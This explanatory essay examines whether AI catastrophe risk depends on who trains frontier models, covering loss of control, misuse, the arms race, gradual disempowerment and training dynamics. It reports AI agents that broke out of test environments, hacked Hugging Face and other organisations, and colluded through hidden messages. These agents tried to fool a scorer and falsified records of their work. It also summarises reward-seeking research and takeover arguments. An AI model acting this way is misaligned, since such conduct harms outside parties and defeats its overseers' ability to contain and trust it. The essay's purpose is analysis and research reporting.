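# Whether Catastrophic AI Risk Depends on Which Actor Trains a Frontier Model

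## What is the disagreement about?

Researchers, company heads and governments disagree about whether the danger of an AI catastrophe depends on who trains the most capable AI models. Some hold that a system its makers cannot control would threaten everyone, whether an American or a Chinese company had built it. Others hold that the builder matters, because some developers are less careful than others or would put a powerful system to worse uses. The dispute bears on policies such as the United States' restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, which some defenders argue keep a dangerous technology from people who would misuse it.

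### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability when it is trained. "General" means one model can write software, work through mathematics and answer medical questions. It can also carry out long tasks as an "agent" once its developer connects it to tools such as a web browser. A frontier developer is an organisation that can train such a model.

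Developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it by hand. They feed an enormous quantity of text, images and other data into a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, that this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations very fast. People in the field call the total computing power "compute". In later stages developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding wanted outputs and penalising unwanted ones. These stages generally take less compute and more human labour.

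Since the first stage needs so much hardware, whoever controls the supply of chips can partly control who reaches the frontier. But Bengio and colleagues write that advanced capabilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a model cheaply on the outputs of a stronger one. Chips also have more than one source. The Chinese food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, without any hardware from Nvidia, the American chip designer.

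That example comes from *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), which describes two industries with very different structures. The American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train their own models. In China, dozens of companies build competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Commentators disagree about whether Chinese models lag by weeks or months. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model placed above the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one public ranking of text models. Opus 4.8 had been at the frontier only weeks before.

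American frontier developers mostly keep their models' weights private and sell access, while Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

### Misalignment and loss of control

A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The developer may reward an imperfect stand-in for what it wants. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The system may also learn the wrong goal even when the developer rewards the right behavior. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

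Loss of control is the much graver outcome in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to this definition that there is no clear path to regaining control. It covers both people passively handing over control and systems actively undermining it. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for the active kind: the system must be able to defeat oversight, it must tend to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

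People disagree about how likely any of this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, but recommends that regulators keep watching for the ingredients. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, cites a series of incidents in which AI agents acted against instructions, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. These breakouts show that the tendency and the opportunity can occur together outside a laboratory exercise. They are not loss of control in the Singapore sense as long as people can still shut the agents down.

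### The two claims

The best-known statement that the builder makes no difference is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). It warns that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds an artificial superintelligence" using something like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. An artificial superintelligence is a system substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, so the claim does not cover the models now on sale. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently intelligent system built this way to develop goals of its own, come into conflict with humanity and win. Their argument does not depend on the builder's nationality or motives. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *Summary* of a proposed treaty is slightly more cautious, calling catastrophe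 the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the opposite view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a throw of dice, and adds that well-built systems could help defend against carelessly built ones. Amodei founded a company on this belief, so he has an obvious interest in its being true. His claim is about how developers behave, so it would apply to a careless firm in San Francisco as much as to one in Beijing. He needs a further argument for his claim, in the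 same essay, that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Holden Karnofsky describes an older version of the split in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, on his blog Cold Takes. People in what he calls the "caution" frame worry about building advanced AI too fast or too recklessly, while people in the "competition" frame worry about which governments and companies build it first. Karnofsky takes both concerns seriously but fears that people will overrate competition, partly because it is easier to get excited about good guys beating bad guys.

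He also says that much of the disagreement depends on how hard it is to align an AI system at all. If present methods cannot do it, careful and careless developers will both fail, and the differences between them hardly matter. If alignment is merely difficult, the amount of care developers take may decide the outcome. If it is easy, few developers will fail, and the remaining question is who benefits. Experts disagreed widely when Karnofsky wrote. He cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5 per cent, some put it above 95 per cent, and others gave estimates throughout the range in between.

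### Three questions inside one phrase

The claim that AI risk "depends on the actor" can mean that the actor affects who would be harmed, how likely a failure is, or what a working system would be used for. A person can consistently accept one of these claims and reject another, and much of the public argument comes from people addressing different ones.

A system that escapes human control and can act across the world would harm even the people who built it. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* had this in mind when they warned that the two countries' race could take all of humanity "off a cliff". In Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky explains why this matters for policy. People who hear only that AI is powerful and dangerous tend to conclude that their own side should build it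 first, while hearing that it could act against its own builders gives them a reason to move slowly and work with others.

Developers can differ in how likely they are to cause a disaster, even if the disaster would be equally bad whoever caused it. Suppose two laboratories keep the same deadly and highly contagious virus, and a leak from either would reach every country. One laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak each year. The other has worn seals and tired staff, and its chance is 1 in 20, which is fifty times higher. If leaks at the two are independent, the yearly chance of at least one is about 5.1 per cent. Closing the careful laboratory lowers that to 5 per cent, while closing the careless one lowers it to 0.1 per cent.

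If the careful laboratory instead had a 90 per cent chance of a leak and the careless one 95 per cent, closing either would hardly help. This is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about superintelligence. Their case for treating all builders alike therefore needs two premises, that the harm would reach everyone and that it is very likely whoever builds it. Many people who accept the first premise reject the second.

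The question of use assumes that the system works and obeys its owners. The worry is that they will use it for surveillance, cyberattack, military advantage or political domination, so it plainly matters who they are. The Associated Press' *China and the US are Competing for AI Dominance* (2026) reports that each country has expressed concern about what AI in the other's hands could do to it, even as worry about rogue AI grows in both. Amodei raises both fears in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He lists loss of control among the technology's risks, and separately warns that if companies like his decline to build AI, it will end up in the hands of authoritarian powers.

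It is easy to confuse the fear that an actor will misuse a powerful AI with the fear that the actor will lose control of it. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of national strength. Use may still matter, but the objection shows that an argument about use holds only for systems that stay under control, so anyone who relies on it has to say how likely that is.

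### Nationality and what it may stand for

A developer's nationality has no direct effect on a training run. What might affect the outcome is a set of more specific properties:

- safety effort, meaning the money, compute, staff and delay a developer spends on making a model safe
- security, or how well it protects the weights from theft
- release policy, above all whether it lets anyone download the model
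- accountability to courts, regulators, outside evaluators and the press
- the intentions of the company and of any government able to direct it.

Each of these can vary within a country as well as between countries. Gul's list of Chinese developers includes an offshoot of a hedge fund, a university spin-off and a food-delivery company, and there is no obvious reason to expect them all to take the same care. Commercial pressure also affects companies across countries. Bengio and colleagues note that competition can push companies to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. Hyams's main evidence against haste comes from an American company, Anthropic, where a researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

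Official attitudes are also complicated. On November 20, 2026, the day after meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) describes both events in the post *Trump on superintelligence*, and adds that the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down and may not mark a change of policy. Such a warning is some evidence of intentions but very little evidence of what any company does in training.

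Nationality can still be a reasonable proxy for these properties. An official can find out where a company has its headquarters far more easily than how hard it works on safety, and if the two are correlated closely enough, this crude test may be the best one available. Nationality bears fairly directly on how a model is used, because a country's laws and institutions determine what its government can order a company to do. Its link to how carefully a company trains the model is looser and needs evidence. A Chinese official who thinks American developers are the greater danger also has to say which property makes them more dangerous.

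### Two kinds of rule

Nationality-based chip denial means refusing buyers AI chips, or remote use of them, because of the country where the buyers are located or headquartered. American chip controls on China are largely of this kind. They cut off developers in the target country, however careful, and leave careless developers elsewhere with access.

An activity-based rule restricts an activity no matter who carries it out. It usually applies to training runs above a set size, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece carried by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), finds similar markers, near 10²⁶ operations, in South Korean rules, a Chinese standards framework and a draft American bill. MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement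 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes much further. It would cap the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking chips and how their owners use them. Rules that target particular actors also use chips for enforcement, so the two kinds of rule differ in whom they stop.

This dispute affects which policies make sense. If every developer is about equally likely to lose control of a very powerful system, a rule that stops only Chinese developers leaves the risk from American developers in place, and a limit on everyone would address the problem better. If Chinese developers are much more likely to lose control, or would put a system they did control to much worse use, denying them chips could remove a large part of the risk, provided it keeps them from reaching the frontier. The two kinds of rule can also be combined. Amodei wants the United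 States to maintain export controls while it seeks coordination with China on safety, and he wants legal limits on the pace of frontier development at home.

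## Which kinds of AI catastrophe depend on who built the system?

Who builds an AI system matters far more for some kinds of catastrophe than for others. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) suggest asking whether a change in one actor's behaviour would reduce the danger. Some harms become much less likely if a terrorist loses access to a system or an engineer becomes more careful. Others stay about as likely, because the situation pushes everyone towards the same risky choices. They call this second kind of risk structural and compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

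### How researchers sort the risks

In 2019 most analysts divided AI risks into misuse, in which people use a system unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use four categories: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They treat a careless laboratory as a separate danger from a system too intelligent for people to control. Bengio and colleagues instead put loss of control under "malfunctions", in the same group as chatbots that invent facts. Their other groups are malicious use and "systemic risks", such as job losses, which come from wide use of AI across society. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

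*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) comes closest to classifying risks by builder, because it sorts them by who is accountable. Its decision tree starts with whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily responsible for the technology. If so, the tree branches on whether the group expected a major impact, anticipated harm, intended harm and acted for a state. If no such group is responsible, the paper classifies the risk as "diffusion of responsibility". Its example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes.

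In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026) lists five kinds of bad outcome: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, a shift of world power to authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine. Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, thinks the hot mess is the most likely if things go badly. He considers what could go wrong for the United States as well as for humanity, so his list includes the shift of power to authoritarian states, which some governments would welcome.

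The Chinese-convened World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has no category for one country dominating others, and it leaves out military uses. It sorts risks by impact, which makes the builder's role hard to see. It puts both loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities under "catastrophic and existential risks", although a developer would prevent them by quite different means.

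Together, these lists cover six kinds of catastrophe: takeover by a misaligned system, lesser accidents, misuse by outsiders, deliberate use by the developer or its government, war caused by the AI race, and a gradual loss of human influence.

### Takeover and lesser accidents

An AI takeover would harm everyone, including the builder, so who builds the system can only affect how likely a takeover is. Bengio and colleagues set out conditions for loss of control. One is the system's tendency to defy people, which depends largely on its training. Another is its opportunity to do so, which depends on where people deploy it: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot has far fewer chances to copy itself than an agent with access to cloud computers. The company that deploys the system may not have trained it, so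 the developer is not solely responsible for the risk.

Barak gives a reason to think that a developer's effort could matter a great deal. He imagines AI systems continually helping to build their successors, and he expects misalignment to grow or shrink in the process because it is unlikely to stay exactly constant. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, and calls this "a matter of execution and investment rather than new discoveries". If he is right, a modest difference in care could cause misalignment to shrink at one developer and grow at another. He bases his optimism on how current models fail. They cut corners on their assigned tasks, but they don't generally pretend to do them while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal, so developers can still use one model to watch another. He accepts that this could change as models become more capable.

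Accidents short of takeover are already happening. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their own test. OpenAI told Fortune that the incident was unprecedented (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The World Internet Conference distinguishes it from incidents at Anthropic, where badly configured test environments had let models reach outside systems. Both companies' models harmed outsiders, and better containment could have prevented this. Both companies are American, but these incidents are weak evidence of how they compare with Chinese developers, whose accidents may be less public.

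Even a plain accident can have structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although observers first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More skilful engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

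### Harm that somebody intends

When an outsider misuses a model, the builder's intentions offer little protection. The outsider chooses the victims, although a pathogen could spread from them to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how, in 2022, researchers took an AI system designed to find non-toxic drugs and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Someone would still have to make and spread such a substance, and Barak argues that physical obstacles like these help explain why such attacks are rare. He thinks biological weapons are the most likely exception, because many people may have access to the materials and lack only the knowledge. For cyberattacks, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run.

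The risk of misuse depends on whom the developer gives access to, which requests its model refuses, and whether it monitors for abuse. Barak asks readers to imagine a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to use an American model. The officer has little reason not to try if the worst outcome is a refusal, but much more if the developer might detect the attempt and expose the whole plan. However, one developer's precautions offer limited protection when outsiders can take their request to a less careful developer. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that the least cautious research group can release a dangerous system even if all the others would have withheld it.

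The builder matters most when the developer or its government is the one doing harm. The victims might be political opponents, a country's own citizens or a rival state, while those in charge may benefit. The properties that count are their intentions and whether anyone can hold them to account. Barak notes that AI systems might not leak, blow the whistle or resign, as officials can when a government orders them to go after its opponents. He doubts that a developer can prevent this by giving its model a good character, because a model on a classified network would rarely know enough to recognise that its task was part of a seizure of power. He also expects governments to want models that refuse fewer requests in such settings. The accountability of the government may therefore matter more than the conscience of the company. (Whether a controlled system in the wrong hands would be as bad as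 an uncontrolled one is a separate question.)

### War brought on by the race

A race between states could end in war even if every AI system does what its owners want and no autonomous weapons are used. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a worry that AI could undermine this by helping one state track another's missiles and submarines. The threatened state might then escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

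In Barak's longer scenario, people blame AI for job losses, data-centre construction slows, and then a terrorist group uses AI in a damaging attack. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models, restricting the best ones to laboratories and national security agencies. Rumours spread about what those models can do. China moves away from open models and starts a secret push towards superintelligence. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. Barak offers this as a rough outline and doesn't give a probability.

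In both accounts, the danger comes from the relationship between the builders. The US government would probably be less alarmed by a powerful model in Britain than by the same model in China, no matter how carefully either developer had trained it. Better alignment might even make a rival more nervous, since a military system that reliably obeys its owners is a more useful weapon.

### Gradual disempowerment

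*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could permanently lose influence over their societies without any AI system seizing power. In this account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests, however imperfectly, because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI replaces people in enough roles, both sources of influence weaken.

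Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and around 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. Businesses make what people want because people have money, mostly from working. If AI does the work more cheaply, much of that money stops reaching households. A company that insists on close human oversight risks losing to competitors that hand decisions to AI. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which increases the need to replace them with AI.

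Something similar could happen to culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to each other. Kulveit and colleagues see a small, early example in "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it online, the conversations entered later training data, and models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

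Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs human guards, who might refuse an order. States that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so they can give them less attention. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies and kept order with AI could ignore its citizens far more.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy government to rescue a failing economy, for example by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, would shift the burden to the state. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them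 for land and energy, and humans could eventually go extinct.

Humans could gradually lose control even if every AI system followed its owner's instructions, so a developer that solved alignment for its own models would not have solved this problem. A developer or country that held back on its own would lose ground to the rest. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent behind it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, limiting how much influence AI systems accumulate, strengthening human control and studying how to align whole societies. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of control.

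*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Barak thinks voters in a working democracy would force their government to respond to widespread economic pain. That depends on whether elections would still constrain a government that no longer needed its voters' work or taxes. Evidence on jobs tests only an early step in these scenarios. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on overall employment, and others that found declines for young workers in exposed occupations. The World Internet Conference cites Bank of Korea research showing that employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs, though the research could not isolate AI as the cause.

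### Where the builder matters most

| Type of catastrophe | Who suffers | How the builder could matter | Property that does the work | Dependence on the builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a misaligned system | Everyone, including the builder | Changes the chance of failure | Safety effort, willingness to hold a system back | Disputed: large if care works, small if nobody can align such a system |
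| Accident short of takeover | Users and bystanders | Changes how often accidents happen and how far they spread | Testing, containment, safety culture | Large |
| Misuse by outsiders | The attackers' targets, or everyone if a pathogen spreads | Controls access and safeguards | Release policy, security, monitoring | Large, but the laxest capable developer may set the risk |
| Deliberate use by the developer or its state | Opponents, citizens, rival states | Chooses the purpose | Intentions, accountability | Very large |
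| War brought on by the race | The warring states and often others | Alarms its rivals by advancing | Number of rivals, gaps between them, mutual trust | Small for care, larger for nationality |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Most people, in every country | Can hold back, at the cost of its position | Competitive pressure, strength of institutions | Small for any one builder |

The developer's nationality matters directly in only two of the six kinds of catastrophe, deliberate use and war between rivals. In the other four, it is at most a proxy for other factors.

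### Hard cases

A developer's care matters much less once someone else has its model's weights. A thief gets whatever good behaviour the developer trained into the model, but can retrain it and run it without the developer's monitoring or access limits. If the thief is a government, a careful company's model can be deliberately used by a state that didn't build it. Hendrycks and colleagues count leaks and theft as organisational risks, even though the eventual damage may be malicious. Security can therefore matter as much as safety effort, and a developer with excellent alignment research but poor security may be more dangerous than its reputation suggests. Publishing the weights has a similar effect, and the developer can't recall them afterwards.

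Negligence is also hard to classify. A company that knowingly skips a safety test doesn't intend a disaster, but calling the result an "accident" can make the company sound blameless. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* put negligent disasters between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed about the word "accident", noting that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like a claim that no particular organisation was at fault. The label affects the remedy, because a government can punish a negligent developer but has nobody obvious to punish for a structural problem.

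Nearly every risk has some structural causes, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category for risks where these are especially important would have vague boundaries. Still, no single builder decides how many rivals it has or how much they trust each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed, and an adversary could reason the same way.

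A policy that reduces one of these risks can increase another. Barak warns that restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies may prevent some misuse but concentrate power. In his story of a first strike, the United States adopts such a restriction for safety, and this helps drive China into its secret programme.

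## Why would a misaligned system threaten everyone, whoever trained it?

The argument that a misaligned system would endanger everyone, whichever country it came from, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier developers in every country train their models by much the same methods.
2. No known method reliably gives a very capable system the goals its developers intend.
3. A very capable system with other goals could act across borders, and people could not stop it.
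4. So the builder's flag protects nobody, including the people who live under it.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the strongest version of the claim that a misaligned system would threaten everyone, whoever trained it, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a model's billions of weights but not the resulting values, so they can't write a goal into the model or inspect the weights to find out what goals it has. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour.

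Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution. Early humans did better if they liked sweet, energy-rich food, but people now make sweeteners that taste sweet and provide almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for would have struggled to predict this, and Yudkowsky and Soares think developers have no better chance of predicting what a superintelligence would want. They also argue that developers will get only one try. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and the first system strong enough to do so may behave differently.

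The second premise has a modest version, that current methods sometimes fail, and a strong version, that they would almost certainly fail on a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strong version, and their claim that the danger is the same whoever builds a superintelligence depends on it.

### Do developers train their models the same way?

American and Chinese developers train their models in broadly the same way. After the first stage of training, they improve their models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often a simple program that checks whether some code runs or an answer is correct. Developers also publish many of their methods, which therefore spread easily between countries. For instance, DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement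 learning algorithm that researchers in other countries now use.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is a partial test of whether similar methods produce similar dangers. The laboratory assessed about 20 models, including models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States. According to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, the leading models did better than human experts at finding errors in biological laboratory protocols, but none could complete a cyberattack from start to finish. The laboratory also found early signs that models could deceive, copy themselves and do AI research. Models trained to reason at length were generally more capable, which also made them less safe. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the findings closely resembled those of Western researchers.

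Because one laboratory assessed models from both countries, its results are more informative than a comparison of companies' own reports. But many of the tests measured what a model can do when asked, which is weak evidence of how often it would defy its developer. Some results are also out of date because AI agents have since carried out real attacks on outside companies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the laboratory's February update, covers more complex cyber scenarios and examines how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. Chinese researchers are evidently looking for the same failures as American researchers.

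Developers who use the same algorithm can still get different results because each chooses its own tasks and graders. A carelessly written grader can reward cheating that a better one would catch.

### How training can teach the wrong goal

A trait can spread during training even if nobody rewards it, as long as it tends to accompany something that earns a reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that passes on unchanged, the equation is:

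change in the trait's average = covariance of the trait with fitness ÷ average fitness

Suppose that in half of its attempts at a programming task, a model peeks at the grader's tests. Attempts with peeking pass 80 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. If training makes attempts more common in proportion to their scores, the covariance is 0.1 and the average score is 0.6, so peeking rises by about 17 percentage points, from 50 to 67 per cent. After a second round it reaches 80 per cent. The developer wanted working code and got a model that usually peeks. (Real algorithms adjust the weights less tidily than this.)

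The paper's first experiment used GRPO to train a very simple system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality, not on the trait the researchers were tracking. Traits that correlated positively with quality still became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a more general framework. It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure pressures they had previously only argued about. The team tested it across several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Working out what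 the grader rewards is one such strategy, because it helps almost everywhere, unlike a trick for passing one kind of test. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis, since reasoning about reward could start out rare in that model and still dominate after training if the tasks were diverse enough. This is worrying for any developer that wants a general-purpose model, because varied training is an obvious way to get one.

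There is also direct evidence that a frontier developer's training has had this effect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied "reward-seeking", in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even against its users' or developers' wishes. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader.

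Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

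| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies differed only in the invented documents, so the larger gap suggests that the later version was influenced much more by its grader's wishes. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with trivial preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little. The researchers had first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, and it identified the correct authority.

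OpenAI did not sell these models, and the study covers only coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, however, vigji (2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't always.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that rewarded truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction, and the improvement carried over to a broad range of alignment tests. This counts against the idea that training can instil good behaviour only narrowly. But a capable reward-seeker would also do well on many alignment tests, so a good score can't show by itself that a model has the intended goals. So the modest version of the second premise, that nobody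 has a method they can show to be reliable, still looks sound. Yudkowsky and Soares expect near-certain failure, but they are extrapolating to systems that don't yet exist.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI has far more money and expertise than most developers, yet its models carried out a large, coordinated attack on another company in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

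OpenAI was running a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. On July 8, one of them started leaving messages in a shared store of software packages, where other agents could find them. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

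Within about four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they tried to fool it. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some deliberately ended their own runs to learn how the scorer worked, giving up their own chance of success to help the "collective". Others tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found successful falsifications, all of them small, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

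About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this project. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, although some were looking for solutions or login credentials. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal test answers. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that an outside company was beyond the scope of their task, but attacked it anyway.

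OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI discovered this access only on July 19, but its customer data and products were unaffected. Amodei, who cites the incident in his case for slowing AI development, accepts that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

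OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training. Elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training had reinforced it. The agents also rarely gave up. On the message board, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI had some warning, because an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

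So a wealthy developer with many safety researchers still trained agents that pursued the wrong goal. But these agents don't closely resemble the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. They were trying to pass a test, which is close to what their training had rewarded, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well its safeguards worked, so their findings can't settle whether a more careful company would have stopped the attack.

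### Anthropic's milder incidents

Anthropic, which presents itself as a cautious developer, searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that provided the test environment.

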